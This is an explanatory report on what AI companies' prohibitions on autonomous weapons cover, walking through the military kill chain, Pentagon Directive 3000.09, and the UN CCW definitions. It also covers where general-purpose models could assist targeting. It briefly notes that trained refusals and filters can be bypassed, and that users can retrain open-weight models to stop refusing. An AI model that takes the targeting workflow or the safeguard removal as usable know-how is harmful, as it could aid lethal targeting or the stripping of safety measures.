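# What AI companies' prohibitions on autonomous weapons exclude in practice

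## How a strike is decided, and where a general-purpose AI model can enter

Most governments and lawyers use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current boom in artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles approaching a warship, entered service in 1980. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it searches, tracks and fires with no input from its operator during the engagement.

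General-purpose models are newer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them (Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best known) to read, write, program and interpret images for almost anybody, rather than for a particular weapon. Several AI companies forbid their customers to use such models for autonomous weapons, but armed forces want to use the models for a great deal of work near weapons, such as reading intelligence and ranking possible targets. How much of that work a prohibition stops depends on its wording, which borrows from the way militaries describe a strike.

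### The targeting cycle

Targeting begins long before a strike. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes how staffs work out which effects would serve the commander's goals, look for objects or people whose loss would produce those effects, and match a missile, a jammer or a cyber operation to each. In deliberate targeting, planners know the target and its location days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for this planning. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *JP 3-60* (2018) divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain.

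Suppose an enemy has a truck that carries ballistic missiles. Its crew hides it under trees, drives out, fires and leaves. Planners have put launchers of this type high on their target list, but they don't know where this one is.

*Find* produces a first detection, such as a flash of heat, a long vehicle in a satellite picture or a suspicious radio message. At this point staff have only a potential target, and many detections turn out to be nothing. A language model could help by reading a day's intercepted messages and pulling out every mention of fuel deliveries to one forest road. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar product already on the market, from the firm Primer. According to its marketing, it filters interference out of intercepted Russian speech, then translates and summarises the speech.

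In the *fix* step, staff point more sensors at the spot to establish what the object is and exactly where it stands. The step ends with what the military calls positive identification. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, could compare a drone photograph with a description of the launcher and list which features are visible and which the branches hide. An error here matters a good deal, since a fuel tanker under a tree looks rather like a launcher.

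*Track* means keeping the launcher under observation until the strike has had its effect. If the drone loses it, staff have to fix its location again. A model could draft the request for a second drone before the first runs low on fuel.

The strike is decided in the fourth step, confusingly called *target*. Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and no-strike lists. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon, and send a recommendation to someone with the authority to approve it. A model could compare the available weapons by range, flight time and likely damage to the neighbouring farm, and rank them.

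In the *engage* step, a unit receives the order and fires. A model might do clerical work here, such as converting the approved option into the message format that the artillery's computers accept. In a different set-up, it might send commands directly to an armed drone.

*Assess* is the last step in the cycle. A model could compare photographs from before and after the strike and draft the first damage report. Commanders may authorise another attack after a confirmed miss, so the report can lead them to start the cycle again.

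These six tasks are illustrations, and there is less public evidence about actual use. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 article from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, lists the jobs that AI tools perform inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. The list covers much of the cycle, including fusing intelligence, identifying objects, tasking forces, estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of a strike. The article also repeats press reports that Claude ran inside Maven during the American strikes on Iran in 2026, but says the degree of human oversight there remains unclear.

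Some AI tools on such a platform are narrower than a general-purpose model, such as vision models trained only to spot vehicles. In Palantir's MetaConstellation, a data platform that Wood and colleagues describe, vision models detect and follow objects, while language software sorts through text and lets an operator ask questions in plain English. A model like Claude or GPT fits most naturally into the language role, between the sensors and the person who decides.

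According to *JP 3-60*, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on intelligence and sensors, while the target and engage steps require labour, forces and decisions. Most of what a language model does well falls in the sensor-heavy steps or in the paperwork just before the decision. A rule about weapons that fire by themselves applies to the other end of the sequence. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the first five steps, from find through engage, with a much shorter approval process.

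### Detecting, selecting and engaging a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon rest on two verbs, "select" and "engage", which presuppose a third, "detect". To detect a target is to notice that something is there. To select it is to settle that an attack will fall on that particular object, person or group. To engage it is to apply force to it, which is how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the word in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Most disputes are about selecting, since people rarely disagree over whether a radar has registered an object or a missile has been launched.

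In a real operation, selecting a target doesn't happen at a single moment. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, follows NATO's procedure for planned strikes and finds that the pool of candidate targets shrinks in stages. Political leaders decide which classes of target may enter at all. Analysts build a file on each candidate, reviewers check whether an attack would be lawful, commanders rank those that remain, and the crew confirms the object's identity before firing. Each stage removes some candidates, so each is part of selection.

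In the simplest case, an officer points to the launcher on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself there. A person has clearly selected the target, so the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that only lock on to a predefined target.

If the officer instead sends an armed drone to circle over a valley and attack any vehicle that matches the launcher's shape and heat signature, the ICRC calls the drone an autonomous weapon, because the officer cannot know in advance which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where. Sari points out that "select" can be read in two ways here. If it covers both choosing a category of target and finding an instance of it, the officer and the machine select together, and selection is not fully automatic. If it covers only finding an instance, the machine does all the selecting, but the definition leaves out the officer's large contribution.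 Sari would settle the matter by looking at how operator and system divide the work. That seems more useful than arguing over the verb, though it gives drafters no equally short wording.

The two cases also differ legally. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The officer who pointed at one launcher can do that before launch, but the officer who sent the drone has no particular vehicle to verify at that point. The ICRC says commanders must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is possible only under tight limits on place, time and type of target. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object and therefore cannot be fully met when the drone takes off.

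The most important case for a general-purpose model is the decision support system, which analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. For example, software ranks forty suspected launchers and an officer approves the top ten. The ICRC puts such tools outside the scope of its paper on autonomous weapons. Sari also separates them from autonomous weapons, because at least one human decision stands between their output and any use of force, but grants that some of them may reduce the operator's part to confirmation. Wood and colleagues worry that people will hand over the important part of the choice while keeping the formal part. In the launcher example, the officer formally selects ten targets, but the software has already set aside the other thirty.

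Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a "semi-autonomous" weapon is one that should attack only targets a person has selected. Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that apart from selection, such a weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, including the ability to seek, detect, identify and prioritise targets. The same hardware can therefore be classed as either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a person's act counts as selecting the target.

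### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes the person's position instead of the machine's function. The campaign group Human Rights Watch set it out in *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories, with a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for human-supervised ones, and out of the loop for fully autonomous ones.

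The phrases are handy but misleading, partly because they do not measure how long a person stays in charge. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. The Phalanx is classed one category further from human control, even though an officer can stop it at any second.

They also leave open which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to the ethics of military AI, warns that the word can refer to anything from high-level strategy to second-by-second operation. A general who orders the destruction of all launchers in the valley tonight is in the strategic loop but not the second-by-second one. Networks make it harder to say which loop matters. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly passes the coordinates to an artillery unit,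 with no person involved. The chain as a whole has nobody in the loop, but it is not obvious which of its parts anyone would call an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. On that view, the label depends on how much time and information the person has, which contract clauses rarely specify. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Task & Purpose, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. The average doesn't establish how long anyone spent on each target, since many staff work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets beforehand. But at that pace,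 "a human approved it" can describe very different amounts of thought.

### Where a company can place a limit

A company that wants to keep its model out of some part of this process can act in four places. The most visible is the usage policy, the public rules for everyone who uses its models, which the company can write and change on its own. A contract with one customer is negotiated, and it may permit things that the public policy forbids or add restrictions. For a defence ministry, the contract usually matters more.

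The company can also train the model to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal works at the moment of use, with no lawyer or inspector present, but the model has little to go on except the request. "Rank these forty vehicles by how closely they match the picture" could come from a targeting cell or from a traffic survey. A company may also supply a government with a different version of the model. Anthropic provides custom models to national security customers (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

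Technical controls on access are the remaining option. The company can decide who gets an account, run filters that block some requests, or keep the model from connecting to software that issues orders to weapons. These measures work only if the company has some control over the system that runs the model. It loses that control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and a capable user can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

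Only the policy and the contract contain wording that can be compared with a legal definition, and in February 2026 such wording became the subject of a public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon excluded the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to DW, his reason was that AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. That reason fits the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" reasonably well if "fully autonomous" means that a human is out of the loop, as it does in the Congressional Research Service's usage. The ICRC's definition is broader and includes the Phalanx even when an officer is supervising it. Under either definition, the exclusion does not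 clearly cover the case of the officer who approves ten launchers as targets from a machine's list of forty.

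## The Pentagon's definition in Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The Pentagon revised it on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the department's other offices but not companies, though OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to it.

### Which version is in force

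On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December there appears to be no public report of a new version. The latest dated evidence that the 2023 text was still in force comes from July. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the revision as still to come, and on 24 July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing terms. The Pentagon may have replaced the text since then without attracting notice. A new version would not affect the contract disputes of February and March 2026, which came before the memorandum, when the 2023 definitions were in force.

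The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few hints about what should change. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which favours fast adoption, reliable and controllable systems, and contracts that don't let suppliers switch a system off. The memorandum defines "controllability" and "chain of command" but not autonomous weapons, so an update could keep the old definition or change it substantially.

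The yearly review may matter more than the deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. If a contract clause refers to the directive without naming a version, the Pentagon could change the clause's meaning by revising its own policy.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

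The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person who operates a weapon or a platform such as a ship. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it works, so whether it uses AI is irrelevant. The Phalanx gun qualifies with 1980 technology, while a drone running the newest vision model does not if a person picks each of its targets.

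The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. They are designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. The directive's glossary doesn't define "fully autonomous", the phrase in Anthropic's contract, so it doesn't establish whether that contract applies to supervised weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group is a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count.

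For American purposes, that rule settles the ambiguity Sari found in "select". If an officer sends a drone over the valley to attack anything shaped like a launcher, the officer has chosen only a type of target. Under the directive, the drone selects the targets, so it is an autonomous weapon. If a satellite is watching a convoy of five launchers and the officer sends the drone against that convoy, the drone can decide which truck to hit first and still be semi-autonomous. The classification is less clear if the officer orders an attack on "every vehicle in the valley at this moment". The directive's examples are all units that move or fight together, so they don't help much with a group of unrelated trucks.

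The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. Read literally, both definitions cover a drone that could find and attack targets on its own but that the army issues only for attacks on targets its operators have picked. This difference is the source of Gubrud's complaint that identical hardware can fall into different classes. The directive partly addresses the complaint. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the same approvals as an autonomous weapon, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside its approval. But these rules govern conduct, and a commander under pressure could break them by changing a setting.

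### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

A semi-autonomous weapon can automate a great deal. The directive names these functions:

| Function | In the hunt for the missile launcher |
|---|---|
| Acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets | The drone's camera picks out a long vehicle under the trees, follows it and matches it to the launcher's outline |
| Cueing potential targets to operators | The drone marks the vehicle on the officer's screen |
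| Prioritising selected targets | Once the officer has chosen three vehicles, the drone puts the one that is preparing to fire at the top |
| Timing of when to fire | The drone waits until the launcher has left the farmyard |
| Terminal guidance | The missile steers itself onto the launcher in the last seconds |

The list is open-ended, so the Pentagon can add other functions. The one condition is that the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

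How much that condition protects depends on what counts as selecting a target. The glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", but identifying potential targets is on the list of things a machine may do. Only the purpose, "for engagement", separates the two. The 2012 version made the difference clearer by defining selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged.

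Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of military technology, has asked whether "select" means anything more than "detect". If selecting is just recognising that an object fits the description of a target, many weapons in the semi-autonomous class already select targets, and the Pentagon has misclassified them. If selecting means deciding on an attack, the classification is consistent, but a semi-autonomous weapon can do all the searching, recognising and sorting, leaving the operator only to approve the attack.

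The text favours the decision reading, because it reserves "the decision to select" to the operator and places no limit on what machines may detect. The practical worry remains, since the text sets no minimum time for the decision and no minimum number of alternatives that the operator must see. The closest requirements concern the controls, which trained operators must be able to understand readily, and which must give clear feedback on the state of the system and show which actions belong to the person and which to the machine. The stated aim is that operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but the controls could meet all of these rules even if an officer had only ten seconds per target.

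The semi-autonomous class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those that lock on only after launch. Such a missile switches on its seeker near the target and homes in on what it finds there. It counts as semi-autonomous partly because its crew is expected to launch it at a time and place that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. If a fuel tanker has driven into the area in the meantime, the missile may hit the tanker. The directive calls that an "unintended engagement", and the missile is still classed as semi-autonomous.

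### Senior review

In practice, calling a weapon autonomous means that some of the department's most senior officials must review it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same group, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

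In the development round, the reviewers check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. They also look at the risk to people and things that are not targets, safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. By the fielding round, the developers must have shown under realistic conditions that the weapon performs, that users have the right training, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

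Four groups of weapons skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
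- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt.

The Phalanx on a crewed warship clearly falls under the defensive exemption. The drone over the valley has no exemption, because it attacks. A weapon that selects human targets without an operator can't qualify for any of the four exemptions. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and legal review, and the department must document why the exemption applies before development and again before fielding.

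The directive allows some work on autonomous weapons to proceed without senior review. Research and early prototypes come before any such review, because formal development starts at a late milestone for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for other projects. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms, among other things.

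An approved weapon needs a new review if developers change its algorithms, missions, targets or environment so much that it no longer matches what the reviewers saw. Replacing an older recognition program in an autonomous drone with a general-purpose model would probably count as such a change. The model might also be hard to reconcile with the department's AI principles, which the directive applies to weapons and which call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Because a general-purpose model is built for almost any task, the developers would have to define its uses in the weapon and test it within them.

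### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A former official from the office that rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version did. Campaigners outside seemed to make the opposite mistake and think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots. The official gave this confusion as one reason for the rewrite and the war in Ukraine as another, since jamming there can cut the link on which a remotely piloted drone depends.

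Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, was more critical and thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because once military staff learn that a weapon they thought forbidden needs only approval, more of them will ask for it.

The directive requires a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force, but it doesn't require a human in the loop. The weapon only has to make that judgment possible. The judgment may be a commander's, made well before the attack, and the requirement doesn't mention each target. In the development round, reviewers look for it in the weapon's "planning and employment processes." The officer with the valley drone could therefore point to choices made before launch,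 such as an hour when the roads are empty, a boundary around the valley and a time limit of forty minutes.

Whether those choices are enough depends on "appropriate", which the glossary does not define. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government called it a flexible term and argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation. This is defensible, because shooting down missiles over the open sea needs less deliberation than using a drone over farmland. But this flexibility also means that the word excludes very little until the reviewers apply it to a particular weapon.

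Official statements have claimed more human control than the directive requires. After Trump ordered the update, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is trivially true if the loop is the whole operation, since someone always switches the weapon on. But "in the loop" usually means that a person commands each attack, and in that sense the claim is wrong, because the directive defines weapons that attack without further input from an operator and sets out how to get them approved.

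The statement was a response to concern in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June 2026 to ask what was being considered in the update, and had not received a reply at the time of the NOTUS report. Gallego feared that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update and trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Reliability only partly answers Gallego's objection, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

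The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in the defence bill it approved on 10 June 2026. The bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, Liang reports, adds requirements for the system. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The bill would also write the senior review into law.

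On a strict reading, these features would make human supervision the minimum, and a drone that keeps flying after jamming cuts its link might not comply. Ukraine has shown that there is demand for such drones. Liang was uncertain whether the bill would pass Congress. The House committee's shorter version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

### Software that only recommends targets

The software that ranks forty suspected launchers for an officer who approves ten is a program on a headquarters server, so it falls outside the directive, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Nobody has to test it under the directive's rules or submit it to the senior reviewers.

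An armed drone with the same function, however, is a semi-autonomous weapon. It finds candidate targets and presents them to an operator, which the directive calls cueing. The directive's list does not explicitly include ranking candidates before the officer has chosen, only prioritising *selected* targets, but ranking would fit under cueing or the list's open-ended wording. The drone then needs testing, a legal review and trained operators, but still no senior review.

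It is unclear whether the directive covers some systems that fall between the server and the drone. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a "weapon system" as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that ranking software wired into an artillery battery's fire control is related equipment, but that would be hard to argue for software that prints a list for a meeting. If the software sends its ten choices straight to the guns, the whole arrangement selects and engages targets without an operator, although no single part of it looks like an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes treating such a chain as a weapon system in its own right.

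This is the part of the directive that critics most want to change. Tan thinks the definitions need updating but not replacing, and that the rush to put AI into weapons has exposed how little people agree on the term "autonomous weapons". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an article from the National Defense University, calls the directive good and necessary but too narrow, because it rests on an assessment of AI that is three to five years old. Horowitz replies that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology.

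Horowitz seems to be right about the definitions. "Select and engage" described the guns of 1980 and would also describe a drone run by a language model. The directive's weak point is its scope. In 2012, a machine that did most of the work of choosing a target was probably mounted on a weapon. A general-purpose model can now do much of that work from an office, where the directive doesn't apply.

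### How closely projects follow the AI guidelines

Software outside the directive is still subject to the department's general guidance on AI. The guidance consists of ethical principles from 2020, six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan for carrying them out. The directive applies the principles and the plan to AI inside weapons too. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is one of the few accounts of how this guidance is carried out in practice.

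The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The auditors questioned ten parts of the department about one project each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the projects as weapons and tools for jobs such as identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, as the tenets encourage.

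Six reported that their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This may be the least worrying of the three figures, since assessments are meant to find risks. It is unclear how thoroughly the other four looked for them.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that all ten projects had taken at least one step to put the governance tenet into practice, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. The survey ran from June to August 2025, when some projects were at an early stage, and the GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The survey did not measure whether any project broke Directive 3000.09 or avoided a senior review.

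The findings on staff bear more directly on the directive, which makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for monitoring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and issuing guidance on how to test it. That officer's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and in April 2026 the officer's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan as unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors that it should define the council's role and address the staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut by two-thirds the funding of the office that evaluates weapons in operational tests. Under the directive, that office sets the standards for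 testing autonomous weapons.

The guidance has also changed. The GAO reports that under Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, Responsible AI is to use models free from usage-policy limits on lawful military applications. A company whose usage policy forbids some weapons work would once have seemed aligned with the department's responsible-AI staff, but under the new strategy its policy is an obstacle for them to avoid.

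## Definitions in the UN negotiations and in states' own positions

The Pentagon's definition binds only American forces. States have tried to agree on a common definition mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A definition therefore has to be acceptable both to governments that want a ban and to those that want no new rules.

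### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first took up "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and then the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Most of the experts in the group are diplomats.

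In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work 2021) quotes the central one, that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". This principle is easy to accept because it rules out hardly any weapons. An officer who sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers is responsible for launching it, even if no one can influence what it hits. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks.

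In 2023 the members gave the group a more demanding task: to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft that delegates called the rolling text because he revised it from session to session. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report containing the elements. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

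The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without opening treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it instead gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. Members will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. The UN Secretary-General had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026.

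The definition in the September report is not law. The report leaves room for a different understanding later, and in den Bosch called the definition "a working characterization". But it is the closest thing to a definition that the United States, Russia, China and the campaigners' allies have all accepted.

### How the wording changed

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The wording comes from Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

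Four versions show how the group got there:

| Version | The equipment | What it can do | The absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | an "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select, and engage" | a human "user" |
| December 2025 | a "functionally integrated combination" | "identify, select, and engage" | a human "operator in the execution of these tasks" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operating the system" |
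| September 2026 | components "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging", with loss of life | "a human being operating the system" |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) recorded the earliest of these. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, listed the December 2025 changes. An intermediate draft had omitted "identify", and the chair restored it.

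It is harder to establish who wanted which word. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegations arguing at the September 2025 session over "lethal", the breadth of the definition and the functions it should list. On the last day they discussed an ICRC suggestion about those functions. In the group's final week of 2026, in den Bosch recorded that it had considered but not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function, but he did not name the delegations behind the proposals. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them either, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

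The December text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a paragraph asking states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September 2026. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. The paragraph dealt more directly than any other with making and supplying the weapons, the activities in which a company might be involved.

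### Taking the definition apart

The change from "and/or" to "and" narrows the definition, because a weapon must then identify targets as well as select and engage them. Suppose a person watches a drone's video and labels each vehicle as a launcher or a tanker, which the drone can't tell apart, and the drone then decides alone which launchers to attack. The November 2024 wording covered this drone because it selected and engaged targets. Under the later wording, a government could argue that the drone falls outside the definition because a person did the identifying. No delegation seems to have made exactly this argument, but the text permits it.

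**Select.** Since December 2025, a person setting the parameters of the targets has not been enough to take a weapon out of the category. The final report adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". According to in den Bosch's statement before the adoption, the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The source for this statement is a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. If the people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in the class to attack, the weapon stays in the category.

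The chair's statement draws nearly the same line as the American directive, and both use the phrase "specific group". Under both, a drone that hunts for anything shaped like a launcher is autonomous, and a drone sent against one convoy of five launchers probably isn't. The statement also makes the meaning of "select" clearer, because it places the decisive choice with the people who plan the attack as well as with the operator.

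**"Engage" and "lethal."** The word "lethal" in the title dates from 2013 and has caused problems since. Read strictly, it would exclude a drone that destroys empty radar stations. The December text addressed this by keeping a system in the category even if someone uses it only to damage objects or cause injury. The final report puts loss of life into the definition, which looks like a retreat. But In den Bosch's recorded understanding is that "is capable of" applies to everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement, which softens the change considerably. A drone with an explosive charge can kill, so it counts even when it hits an empty truck. A device that can only jam radars appears to fall outside the definition.

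The word "capable" bases the definition on what a system can do, so an army cannot exclude a weapon by declaring that it built the weapon for another purpose. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode should qualify even if its crew normally fires it by hand. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on what a weapon is intended to do.

**Without intervention.** A supervisor who could stop the weapon but does nothing has not intervened, so the definition covers supervised weapons such as the Phalanx gun. It excludes weapons that need a person to approve each target, because that approval is an intervention. Neither the definition nor the American directive sets a minimum time for the approval.

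The December 2025 draft was stricter about what counted as intervention, because it referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting or engaging targets. Later versions omit that phrase, so on a loose reading an operator who only steers the drone towards the valley has intervened. That reading would make the definition meaningless, and the chair's remarks about classes of targets count against it, but a government that wanted to keep a particular drone out of the category could find some support for it in the text.

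### Decision support

The December text doesn't mention software that ranks or recommends targets for a person. Its rules apply to LAWS, and a program that only gives advice doesn't engage targets. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), makes the same distinction, using the example of a vision system that draws a person's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them.

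The December text recommends that states guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output more than it deserves. A person who only supervises an autonomous weapon may well have this bias. But an officer who has to approve ten launchers from a list of forty is at least as prone to it, and the recommendation does not cover that officer.

Sari argues that some of this software could still come under the definition. The older phrase, "functionally integrated", suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would be excluded, he says, because the battery can fire without the data. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. It could cover a network in which one sensor captures the data, an analytical program processes it, and a weapon somewhere else receives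 the result, even though the devices doing each job can change by the hour. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations understand differently, but Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing.

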